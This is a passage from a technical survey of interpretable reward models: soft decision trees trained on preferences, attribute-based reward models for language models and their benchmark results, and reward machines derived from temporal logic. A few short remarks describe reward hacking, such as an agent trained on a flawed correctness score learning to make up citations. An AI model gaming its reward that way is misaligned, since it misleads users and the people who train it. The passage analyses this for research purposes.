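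Even the hard output is slightly awkward to trace, because following the likelier branch at each node can lead to the wrong leaf. Suppose the root sends an input left with probability 0.6, the left node splits its share evenly, and the right node sends 90% of its share to one leaf. Each leaf on the left has probability 0.30, but the most probable leaf is on the right, with 0.36. To find it, a reader has to compute all the path probabilities.

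The hard output also gives the agent a coarser signal. When the soft output rises from 0.51 to 0.8, the hard output stays the same, but when the soft output falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the hard output drops by a full point. Small rewards for partial progress help an agent learn, and Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards are too sparse for complex tasks such as the Atari games, where the soft output gave the best results.

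A soft reward of 0.8 means that the input matches the node's weights fairly strongly, not that the state is 80% as good as the best one. An agent can increase the reward by strengthening the match, whether or not anybody would prefer the result.

The soft output also undermines the main argument for interpretability by design, that the explanation and the reward are the same thing. If the agent trains on the average while a person reads the most probable path, the person sees a simplified version of the reward. An example from outside reward learning shows how much the averaging can contribute. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compared classifiers on a problem with only two input features. A soft tree with 64 leaves scored about 90%, close to a neural network, while a standard tree scored about 57%. The paper concedes that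 the soft tree offers little or no interpretability.

Raising β until the two outputs nearly agree brings back the original problem with threshold tests, because the node almost stops learning. If β goes from 1 to 5, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.999, but the slope of σ at that point drops from 0.16 to 0.005.

### Learning what digits are worth

Kalra and Brown tested the trees on grids whose cells each show a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The digit's value is the cell's true reward. The learning algorithm receives only the images and the preference labels, so it has to learn both how to tell the digits apart and how much reward each one gives. The agent can move in four directions, and each move succeeds 80% of the time.

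The grids had five by five cells for the digits 0 to 1 and 0 to 3, and ten by ten for the digits 0 to 9. The trees had simple nodes and depths of one, two and four. The comparison model was a neural network with two convolutional layers, trained on the same labels. The table gives the true return of the resulting policies as a percentage of the best possible return, averaged over 100 grids.

| Digits | Preset leaves, soft | Preset leaves, hard | Interpolated, soft | Interpolated, hard | Neural network | Random policy |
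|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 92.37 | 82.27 | 99.98 | 100 | 98.2 | 7.38 |
| 0–3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 98.06 | 95.27 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| 0–9 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 | 7.9 |

Soft trees with interpolated leaves perform nearly as well as the network. For the digits 0 to 3, their learned leaf values are also close to the true rewards, although none of the labels contained a number.

Small differences in this table probably mean little. When the only rewards are 0 and 1, a preset leaf and an interpolated leaf are the same function under the soft output, since each mixes 0 and 1 in a learned proportion. Yet one tree scored 92.37% and the other 99.98%. Something other than leaf type, such as the random starting weights or the training settings, must account for the gap.

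The gap of 26 points for the digits 0 to 3 is harder to dismiss, and there Kalra and Brown could see what had gone wrong. With preset leaves, the two leaves on the left both gave 0 and the two on the right both gave 3, and all three nodes had learned almost the same visual feature. Kalra and Brown credit the success of interpolated leaves to their flexibility in producing any real number. This can't be the full explanation, because the average of a preset leaf can also take any value between 0 and 3. Here the preset list contained exactly the right rewards, so the tree could have represented the answer, but training didn't find it.

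The gradient at the leaves may explain this. If $Q_k$ is a leaf's probability for the preset reward $r_k$, and $\bar r$ is the leaf's current average, then the slope of $\bar r$ with respect to the score behind $Q_k$ is $Q_k(r_k - \bar r)$. A leaf that starts with equal probabilities has an average of 1.5, so when training pushes its value up, the slope for the reward 3 is three times the slope for 2. Once the average passes 2, further increases push the score for 2 down, so leaves tend to end up at the extreme values. When both leaves under a node have the same value, it makes no difference which way the node sends an input, so the node's weights stop getting any useful signal and the tree is left with a single working test.

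Kalra and Brown tried to fix this with a penalty from Frosst and Hinton, who had also seen nodes get stuck sending nearly everything one way. If α is the average share of inputs that a node sends to one side, the penalty for that node is proportional to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - \alpha)$$

The penalty is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 for a split of 99 to 1. Frosst and Hinton found that it made their classifier more accurate, but here it made the nodes much harder to read. It encourages even splits whether or not they are meaningful.

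With the hard output, the interpolated trees lost 2.8 points for the digits 0 to 3 and 4.4 points for 0 to 9. The larger tree has 16 leaves for ten different rewards, so the loss came from its reliance on averaging and not from a shortage of leaves. On 25,000 new comparisons, the tree's soft output picked the preferred trajectory 90.83% of the time, its hard output 81.78%, and the network 92.40%. The agent's loss may have been smaller than this drop in accuracy because many of the comparisons the hard output got wrong were between trajectories of similar value.

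### Reading a node that looks at pictures

Each simple node has 784 weights, one per pixel, so even the small tree has 2,352. Kalra and Brown visualize them with an activation heatmap for each node. They start with a blank image, switch each pixel on and off, and record how much the routing probability changes.

The heatmaps for the digits 0 to 3 suggest that the root uses pixels in the lower centre to send 1s and 2s left and 0s and 3s right. The left node seems to respond to the vertical stroke of a 1 and the curves of a 2, and the right node to the middle cusp of a 3 and the left side of a 0. Kalra and Brown also trained a tree directly on the true value of each digit and found its heatmaps no easier to read, so learning from comparisons did not seem to make the tree less readable.

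Such heatmaps are usually post hoc explanations, like the saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues criticized. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites tests in which appealing maps failed to reflect the model's parameters.

This objection doesn't apply to a simple node. Switching on pixel j changes the routing probability from $\sigma(\beta b)$ to $\sigma(\beta(w_j + b))$, which depends only on that pixel's weight and two constants. The effects of several pixels add up before σ is applied, so the heatmap shows the model's actual parameters and leaves out only the node's constant. In a convolutional node, a pixel's effect depends on its neighbours, so switching on one pixel at a time can miss patterns that the node responds to. The heatmap is then an ordinary post hoc explanation, even though the node is part of a tree. On the digits 0 to 3, Kalra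 and Brown found the heatmaps about equally readable with both kinds of node, but they did not use heatmaps for Atari, where earlier attempts had given mixed results.

Their other method works with any node. They sort a set of states by the probability of going left and examine the resulting sequence, which they call a synthetic trace. For the digits 0 to 3, the trace shows that images with a vertical stroke go left and rounder ones often go right. Some 2s also go right, toward the leaves meant for 0s and 3s, so the split is less clean than the heatmaps suggested.

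A trace shows what a node does with particular images, but the reader still has to guess what those images have in common. This is fairly easy with digits but harder with Atari, where Kalra and Brown show only the first and last state of each trace, and two video frames can differ in many ways at once. They call traces an approximation of a full explanation, which seems right, and a wrong guess could look as convincing as a correct one. They also knew the true rewards when they read the trees, which makes guessing easier. Traces did help them spot faults in the Atari rewards, but interpreting a trace is more like forming the hunches that Michaud and colleagues had to test with handmade pictures than like reading "x ≥ 8".

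Both methods became less useful as the tree grew. In the tree of depth four, the root roughly separates digits with vertical strokes from digits with curves, but 2, 3, 5 and 8 appear on both sides because people write them both narrow and round. The nodes below divide these groups by how far the strokes spread or by the shape of the curves. No branch matches a rule such as "high digits are good", and a reader has to follow the same digit down several paths to find its reward. Kalra and Brown could see some trends in this tree but found it hard to say exactly how it routed the digits.

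### Simpler tests

One way to make a node more readable is to make it depend on fewer features. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, measured how many features a node really uses. If $\rho_j$ is feature j's share of the total weight, ignoring signs, the effective number of features is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_j \rho_j^2}$$

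Four features with equal weights give N = 4, and a single feature with all the weight gives N = 1. On 64-pixel images of digits, the nodes of an ordinary DDT used 45 pixels on average. Yang added a term to the training loss that favours concentrated weights, which reduced the average to 9 pixels and raised accuracy from 92.3% to 94.6%. Two standard penalties on large weights raised accuracy slightly more, to 94.9% and 96.0%, but left the nodes using 30 and 43 pixels. On a wine dataset with 13 named measurements, Yang's term reduced the average number used from 8.9 to 1.5, but accuracy also fell, from 100% to 93.9%.

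The effective number of pixels per node averaged 9 but varied a lot. The heaviest pixel held 70% of a node's weight on average, and a node with exactly that share would have an effective number of about 2, so a minority of nodes must still have used many more. Using fewer pixels also probably doesn't make an image node easier to understand, since a reader can learn more from a blurry 1 than from a single bright dot. On the wine data, by contrast, a node that depends mostly on one named measurement is clearly easier to read. Yang tested classifiers and policies rather than rewards, and did not have people read the trees. Yang also kept the soft output, so the problem of averaging over many paths remains.

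Another approach is to turn the soft tree into an ordinary one. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, a paper about policies, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) consider a DDT uninterpretable as it stands because its splits are probabilistic. They describe the usual conversion, crispification, which keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each node and makes the split hard. Trees generally perform worse when they are crispified after training. Yang's figures show why, since the heaviest pixel in an ordinary DDT node held only 4% of the weight on average, and crispification would discard the other 96%.

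Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, avoids converting soft trees to hard ones by training hard trees with single-feature tests from the beginning. Each node makes a hard decision during prediction, but a straight-through operator lets the algorithm compute gradients as if the decision were soft. These gradients are approximate, but people read the same tree that was trained. Marton applied the method to tabular data and to policies. A reward tree trained this way would have no gap between its soft and hard outputs, but it would still give the agent a coarse signal, and its tests would be worth reading only if each feature meant something on its own.

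## Decision trees and other readable scoring rules for language models

When developers train a language model on human feedback, the reward model usually scores a finished answer with one number. A threshold tree can't compute this score directly from text, because its tests need a fixed list of numbers that each mean something. Knowing whether the fifth word is "not", for example, reveals little about whether the answer is good. A neural network can turn any text into a list of several thousand numbers, but the numbers are unlabeled, so a test such as "number 812 is at least 0.3" is as hard to interpret as a test on a single pixel.

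The usual solution is a two-layer model. The lower layer scores the answer on a few named attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness, length and safety. It is usually a language model too, since judging correctness requires understanding the text. The upper layer combines the scores into a preference using a rule simple enough for a person to read.

A readable scoring rule may need only a short list of attributes. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that in six well-known preference datasets, five to ten plain-language concepts accounted for much of the preference signal. One of its examples is answering in several paragraphs with headers, which few people would list if asked what makes an answer good.

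### Weighted sums

The simplest upper layer multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to rate answers on 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality and readability. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted which answer people preferred:

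$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c\,(a_c - b_c)\Big)$$

Here $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the two answers' scores on feature c, rescaled to average 0, and $\lambda_c$ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\sum_c \lambda_c a_c$ as the reward for answer A. When GPT-3.5 scored the answers in conversations with an assistant, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality.

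With Flan-T5, a smaller scorer, the largest weight was +0.420, on a feature called "fail-to-consider-context". Despite the name, high scores on this feature probably mean that an answer does consider the context, because good answers score high and bad ones low in the published examples, which use GPT-3.5's scores. Someone who saw only the weights would conclude that the model rewards answers for ignoring the context.

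To test the models, Go and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, and had another language model, Claude 2, compare it with a random answer from the same set. Claude 2 preferred the selected answer 81% of the time when GPT-3.5 did the scoring, 74% when Flan-T5 did, and 59% when an ordinary preference model built from the same Flan-T5 did. On a second dataset the three figures were 67%, 58% and 56%, and the difference between the last two is well within the margin of error.

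The weighted sums were also more stable. When the researchers trained two copies on separate halves of the data and used one to select answers, the two copies' scores stayed much closer together than with ordinary models. This makes sense, because 14 weights (one for each of the 13 features and one for length) leave little room for fitting noise.

Fixed weights cannot adapt to the prompt, but safety should count for more when someone asks about explosives than when they ask for help with algebra. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, scores 19 attributes and chooses new weights for each prompt. Its upper layer is only partly readable, because people can see the weights for a given prompt but not why the neural network, which has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, chose them.

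Wang and colleagues also found that most attribute scores rose with verbosity. They corrected this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen so that the correlation with verbosity was zero on a reference dataset. An agent trained on the reward would write texts unlike those in the dataset, so the correlation could return.

### Trees over differences in scores

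A decision tree can express rules that a weighted sum can't, such as "length matters only if both answers are about equally helpful". In *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees*, Li (2025), of the open-source group RLHFlow, fitted trees to HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each test in the trees compares the difference between two answers' ratings with a threshold.

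The algorithm grows the tree greedily, choosing the split with the lowest total log-loss. This is the same negative-logarithm penalty as before, except that the predicted probability of a choice is how often the judge made that choice among the pairs on the same side of the split. If the judge preferred the first answer in five of ten pairs, the loss before splitting is 6.9. A split that groups four of those five pairs with one of the other five reduces the loss to 5.0. Li stopped at a depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves.

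The judge can be a person or a language model, and Li first used the trees to compare judges. Li showed 34 language models 2,448 pairs of answers, each in both orders, and discarded choices that changed with the order. Thirteen models were consistent less than half the time, partly because they had no option to declare a tie. Li dropped models that were consistent less than 20% of the time and fitted a tree to each remaining model's choices, using the human ratings as inputs.

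The trees for people and for GPT-4o both tested helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, tested verbosity first, which Li takes as evidence that it overvalues long answers. These trees are post hoc explanations of existing judges. The similarity between people and GPT-4o is less informative than it looks, because HelpSteer2 defines helpfulness as the overall helpfulness of the answer, which is almost the same question as which answer is better. A tree that tests helpfulness first doesn't explain what makes an answer helpful.

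Li then built reward models of the same form. The larger one started from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, an ordinary reward model with 27 billion parameters. Li retrained only its last layer to predict the five human ratings, then fitted a tree to the differences between two answers' predicted ratings. The tree's first test is on the difference in helpfulness, with thresholds around ±0.03. These thresholds are tiny compared with the 0 to 4 scale of the human ratings, so the tree seems mostly to pick the answer with the higher predicted helpfulness.

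### Two answers and a small tree

Suppose someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell. Answer A just gives the correct year, 1989. Answer B is three polished paragraphs that put it in 1991. The lower layer produces these scores:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| A minus B | −0.2 | +2.3 | −2.0 |

The upper layer is a two-level tree whose leaves give the probability that a person prefers A:

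```
helpfulness difference ≥ 0.5?
  yes: verbosity difference ≥ 2?
         yes: 65%
         no:  90%
  no:  correctness difference ≥ 1?
         yes: 70%
         no:  20%
```

Response A isn't clearly more helpful than the other response, so the tree compares their correctness next. A is clearly more correct, so the tree gives it a 70% chance of being preferred, and a reader can follow the reasons.

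Suppose B's confident tone leads the network that scores correctness to give B 3.5 instead of 1.5. The difference shrinks to 0.3 and the tree gives A only a 20% chance. The path now reads "A is not clearly more helpful and not clearly more correct", which sounds as reasonable as before, so nothing in the tree reveals the mistake. A reader would have to check the year themselves to find it, but could then trace it to the correctness score, which an ordinary reward model would not allow.

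Another flaw is that the tree's prediction can depend on which response comes first. If B comes first in the original example, all the differences change sign and the pair ends up in the 20% leaf, which implies an 80% chance for A instead of 70%. A weighted sum always gives consistent answers in either order, but a tree over differences does so only if its builder ensures it.

### Benchmark scores and current standings

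RewardBench, a standard test from 2024, measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. In January 2025, Li's two tree models scored 95.4 and 94.5, compared with 94.3 and 93.1 for the ordinary models they started from. The larger tree model ranked first. ArmoRM had scored 89.0 in 2024, compared with 83.6 for its starting model.

The readable upper layer didn't lower accuracy here, but the improvement may not come from the tree. Li also trained the models further on human ratings and didn't test a different rule for combining the same predicted ratings. ArmoRM's extra training likewise makes it hard to tell how much its structure helped.

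These rankings are also out of date. Stanford's AIMS Lab lists RewardBench as saturated, meaning top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between good models. By September 2025, ArmoRM had fallen to 24th place, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*. In most categories, a model must pick the one right answer out of four. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, leads their table of 21 top models with 84.1. The starting model for Li's larger tree scored 75.3, and the sparse-feature model of Zhang and colleagues scored 73.8. The table includes no decision-tree model.

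The gap is larger on RM-Bench, which also tests models on pairs of answers. In the comparison reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the best version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 96.0, ArmoRM 69.2 and the starting model for Li's tree 67.6. On the hardest pairs, that starting model scored 42.1, which is worse than guessing. These weaknesses may well carry over to the tree, because it can only use what the lower layer provides.

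### Adding named features to a text model

*Preference learning in shades of gray*, by Oprea and Bâra (2026), adds four named features to a neural network's representation of the text: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. Oprea and Bâra tested ten models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs.

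The features improved all ten models. In the best one, based on the DeBERTa text encoder, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 72% to 83%, and ROC-AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Adding only the toxicity feature raised ROC-AUC to 0.80, compared with 0.79 for similarity, 0.77 for length and 0.76 for refusals.

These gains are surprisingly large given that the features barely differ between preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the distributions of similarity to the prompt were almost identical. The refusal rate was 72 to 73% in both groups, so high that the indicator probably flags many answers that aren't refusals. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gains to interactions between features that are weak on their own. That is possible, but another group should replicate the result before anyone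 relies on it.

They also warn that reward models may amplify biases, such as a slight preference for longer and more positive answers. These biases are small in their data, where the correlation between positive sentiment and being preferred was about 0.02. Their bias figures describe the dataset, so they don't demonstrate amplification, which would mean that the trained models favour such answers more strongly than people do.

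Their model is also less readable than a weighted sum. With h for the network's representation of the text and f for the four features, the reward is

$$r = w \cdot h + \phi \cdot f + \psi \cdot (h \odot f)$$

Only the middle term is readable, because the first is an ordinary reward model and the third lets each feature's effect depend on the unreadable representation. Oprea and Bâra therefore explain the model's choices with SHAP and LIME, two post hoc methods that estimate how much each word contributed.

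### Errors in the attribute scores

The best argument against calling two-layer models interpretable is that the hard part of the judgement happens in the lower layer. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to attribute-based models in general, citing the "persistent lack of transparency in individual attribute scores".

The errors in these scores can be serious. In one of Go and colleagues' examples, an answer attributes the Mona Lisa to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica in the late 18th century". GPT-3.5 gave it an above-average factuality score of 0.28 and the same score for detail as the correct answer. The correct answer still scored higher on the three features with the largest weights, by 1.23 to 0.71. But the false answer would have outscored an answer with average scores on those features, and the weights would have made this look like a preference for helpful, detailed and factual answers.

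Correctness seems especially hard to score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measured how well six attributes can be recovered from reward models' internal representations. On the harder version of the test, the starting model for Li's larger tree scored 50.5 for correctness and between 65.8 and 82.3 for the other five attributes. ArmoRM scored 44.9 for correctness. Li retrained only the last layer, so the tree's correctness ratings have to come from the starting model's representations.

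Asking a language model for scores directly has its own problems. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3-70B mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1 when asked to rate answers between 0 and 1. The paper also reports that the model's ratings were unreliable when a rule was irrelevant to the text, such as a rule about animal protection applied to a conversation about cybercrime.

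A broad attribute can also hide uneven performance. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether reward models score safe answers higher than unsafe ones. ArmoRM, whose attributes include safety, scored the safe answer higher in 90.5% of pairs about information hazards but only 76.4% of pairs about discrimination.

Researchers can try to inspect the lower layer, but the tools are still unreliable. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) estimated how much each internal component of ArmoRM adds to its reward, then compared these estimates with the components' measured causal effects. The rank correlation was −0.03, so the estimates did not predict which components mattered.

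### Judge or training reward

A wrong score on a benchmark affects one comparison, but during training the agent can learn to produce whatever causes the error. If made-up citations raise the correctness score, the agent will learn to make up citations, and the tree will keep giving its answers higher correctness scores.

Li's trees and Oprea and Bâra's models have only served as judges on benchmarks and test data. Go and colleagues used theirs to select among finished answers, which applies some of the same pressure as training but doesn't change the language model. Good benchmark results don't guarantee that such models would work well in training. Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model can be a poor training reward, especially if it comes from a different model family than the language model being trained.

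*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used mixtures of ArmoRM's attribute scores to label pairs of answers, then trained a one-billion-parameter language model on the labels. It also used ArmoRM's attribute scores to measure success, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model had learned to exploit errors in those scores.

Other readable rules have served as rewards. In *AutoRule* (2025), a language model checks each answer against a list of rules, and the share it satisfies becomes part of the reward, so an answer that follows six of eight rules gets 0.75 for this part. The rest of the reward comes mainly from an ordinary reward model, whose score is added to this share. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also trained language models with a reward model based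 on rubrics (written lists of criteria), though a language model still judges whether an answer meets them.

Li's trees would need some modification first, because they take two answers and return a probability, whereas most reinforcement learning needs a number for a single answer. A developer could compare each new answer with a fixed reference answer and use the probability as the reward. But a tree with eight leaves can return at most eight different values, so this reward would be as coarse as the hard output of a DDT.

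## Turning a temporal-logic formula into a reward

Trees and weighted sums score one step or one finished answer at a time, so they are poorly suited to tasks that depend on the order of events. Suppose a robot has to fetch a coffee, then deliver it to an office, and never break a plant. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same task as its running example, on a grid where the robot breaks a decoration by stepping on it.

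In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a robot should earn 1 for entering the office if it has fetched the coffee and 0 if it hasn't, so its position alone doesn't determine the reward. The robot starts in cell (4, 6), goes left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), comes back, and goes down twice to the office at (4, 4), earning 1. If it had gone straight down from the start, its last step would have been the same, but it would have earned 0. The policy also needs information about the past, because the robot is in (4, 6) twice and should go left the first time and down the second.

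Translating a temporal-logic formula into a reward adds the missing feature, "has coffee", to the state automatically. People supply the formulas here, though algorithms can also infer them from behaviour.

### Writing the task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines atomic propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four operators about time.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
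| X a | a is true at the next step |
| G a | a is always true, from now on |
| F a | a is true now or at some later step |
| a U b | b eventually becomes true, and a is true at every step until then |

With propositions for standing at the coffee machine, in the office and on a plant, the task is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{plant} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}\,(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{office})$$

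Without the brackets, the formula would be "F coffee ∧ F office", which would also accept a robot that visits the office first, then gets the coffee and never returns. The formula above still lets the robot enter the office empty-handed as long as it comes back with coffee. Adding "¬office U coffee" would forbid that.

Many standard control tasks have very short formulas. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) writes balancing a pole as "G up" and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there as "F G up". Swapping the operators gives "G F up", which allows the pendulum to fall as long as it keeps returning to the top.

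LTL describes trajectories that never end, but most training episodes do end, so researchers often use LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which evaluates the same symbols on a finite sequence. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that on finite traces, "F G up" and "G F up" both mean that the pendulum is up at the last step. A pendulum that hung down for the whole episode and reached the top only at the last step would satisfy both.

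### From formula to automaton to reward

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A program translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, and attaches rewards to the result. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns a policy from those rewards.

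An automaton is always in one of a few states, and the propositions that are true at each step determine which state it enters next. The coffee task needs four states.

```
no coffee    -- coffee -->  has coffee
no coffee    -- plant  -->  failed
has coffee   -- office -->  delivered
has coffee   -- plant  -->  failed
(otherwise the state stays the same)
```

The automaton starts in "no coffee", and the episode ends at "delivered" or "failed". "Delivered" is the accepting state, so entering it pays 1 and every other step pays 0. The run from (4, 6) looks like this:

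| Step | Robot enters | True proposition | Automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 6) | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 6) | none | has coffee | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 5) | none | has coffee | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | office | delivered | 1 |

The learning algorithm combines the automaton with the environment by treating each pair of cell and automaton state as one state. Cell (4, 6) without coffee and cell (4, 6) with coffee are then different states, so a reward on single steps and a policy that looks only at the current state are enough. This makes the problem larger, since a grid of 100 cells becomes 200 pairs, not counting those where the episode is over.

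Someone also has to supply a labelling function, a program that determines which propositions are true at each step. This is trivial on a grid, but a real robot would have to recognize a broken plant from camera images. If it fails, the reward will be wrong even though the formula still looks sensible. Two-layer reward models for text have the same weakness in their attribute scores.

Tasks that never end, such as patrolling a building, need a different kind of automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts an endless run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a variant of the Büchi automaton to reinforcement learning because an earlier type, the Rabin automaton, had caused problems. A reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state doesn't quite match the formula, because it favors a robot that visits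 every two steps over one that visits every ten, even though both satisfy the formula equally well.

### Reward machines

The coffee automaton, with its reward of 1, is a simple case of a reward machine. A reward machine also moves between finitely many states depending on which propositions are true, but it can give any reward on any transition. In the general form, each machine state has its own reward function over the environment's states and actions.

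An ordinary reward function, such as a reward tree, is a reward machine with one state. One could also build a machine with a different small tree for each stage of a task. Toro Icarte and colleagues used the general form for a simulated running robot, which received 1,000 for every lap between two points and a small penalty for applying force to its joints. Reward machines can also express loops and subtasks that the agent may do in either order. Because they have a finite number of states, they can't count events without limit.

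The learning algorithm can use this structure too. If the robot enters the office without coffee, a standard algorithm learns only that this brought no reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues also compute the reward the machine would have given for the same step in each of its other states, so the algorithm learns how to finish the delivery before the robot has picked up a coffee. On the running task, this method averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training. Standard training on the same machine was no better than a random policy after 30 million steps.

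### Sparse rewards and shaping

The robot gets no reward from the formula until it happens to complete the whole task. On a large grid this may take a very long time, and until then the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

One remedy is shaping, which adds small rewards for progress. It needs a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which makes a reward t steps in the future count for only γᵗ of its value. Each machine state u gets a number Φ(u), called its potential, and the reward for moving from u to u′ becomes

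$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

Over a run, all the potentials cancel except the one at the start, so every run's total reward changes by the same constant and the best policy stays the same.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine itself. Each state's potential is the negative of the best return available from it, assuming every transition takes a single step. With γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 when the episode ends.

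| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uneventful step without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| Picking up the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Uneventful step with coffee | 0 | 0.10 |
| Breaking a plant without coffee | 0 | 0.90 |
| Breaking a plant with coffee | 0 | 1.00 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1 | 2.00 |

Shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, even though the last column makes it look as if the designer wanted the plants broken and didn't care about picking up coffee. With shaping, breaking a plant on the first step returns 0.9, wandering around forever returns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and the four-step delivery returns 1.63. Without shaping, the returns are 0, 0 and 0.73, so shaping adds 0.9 to each. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention the reward for broken decorations and explain that they can't remove it, because the guarantee requires the same potential for good and bad endings.

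In the experiments, shaping helped standard learning on grids but not in continuous environments. In one continuous environment with several tasks at once, shaping made every method worse.

### Discounting can favour the riskier policy

Even without shaping, discounting can make the agent learn a policy that satisfies the formula less often, because it makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. Suppose one route delivers the coffee at step 5 but breaks a plant 20% of the time, and a safe route always delivers it at step 10 and never breaks one. With γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 0.52 and the safe one 0.9⁹ = 0.39, so the agent learns the risky route even though the safe one satisfies the formula more often. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.77 and 0.91, and it learns the safe route.

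*Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) proves that if some policy satisfies the formula, maximizing the discounted reward will find such a policy once γ is above a threshold. But the threshold depends on the environment. It is about 0.956 in the example, and would be about 0.998 if the risky route failed only 1% of the time. Someone who doesn't know the risks therefore can't tell whether their γ is high enough. Alur and colleagues prove that no general translation from LTL to discounted reward machines preserves the best policy if the environment's probabilities are unknown and the translation leaves the environment unchanged.

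Several methods avoid this problem. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets the discount factor vary from state to state. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that suitable reward bounds and discount factors exist for a similar reward scheme, but lists guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem.

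Another option is to drop discounting and maximize the average reward per step over an endless run. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows why this needs a reward machine with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit doesn't change the average over an endless run, so rewards on single steps can't distinguish a car that goes once from one that never goes. A reward machine can distinguish them by tracking whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one, and giving a reward of 1 for every step spent in the one-visit state. The paper proves that every LTL formula can be translated into such a machine and gives an algorithm that approaches the best policy in the limit, with no bound on how long this takes.

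### Why no number of steps is always enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that for most LTL formulas no algorithm can have such a bound, so its absence is not a flaw in that algorithm.

The argument uses two similar environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g with two actions and has to satisfy "F h", meaning that it eventually reaches h. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with a small probability p, action 2 leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it always chooses the action that can lead to h, and with probability 0 if it always chooses the other.

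Until the agent leaves g for the first time, it has no way of telling the environments apart and can only guess. The chance that it has left at least once in N tries is at most

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With p = 0.001 and 1,000 tries, this probability is 63%. With p = 0.000001, it is 0.1%. To be within a small margin of the best policy with probability 1 − δ, an algorithm needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) tries. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 tries in the first case and 1.6 million in the second. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of tries is enough for every environment.

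Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that isn't finitary. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether it is true, as with "a ∧ X a", which takes two. For finitary formulas, they show algorithms with guarantees do exist. The coffee task is not finitary, because a robot that hasn't delivered the coffee yet may still deliver it later.

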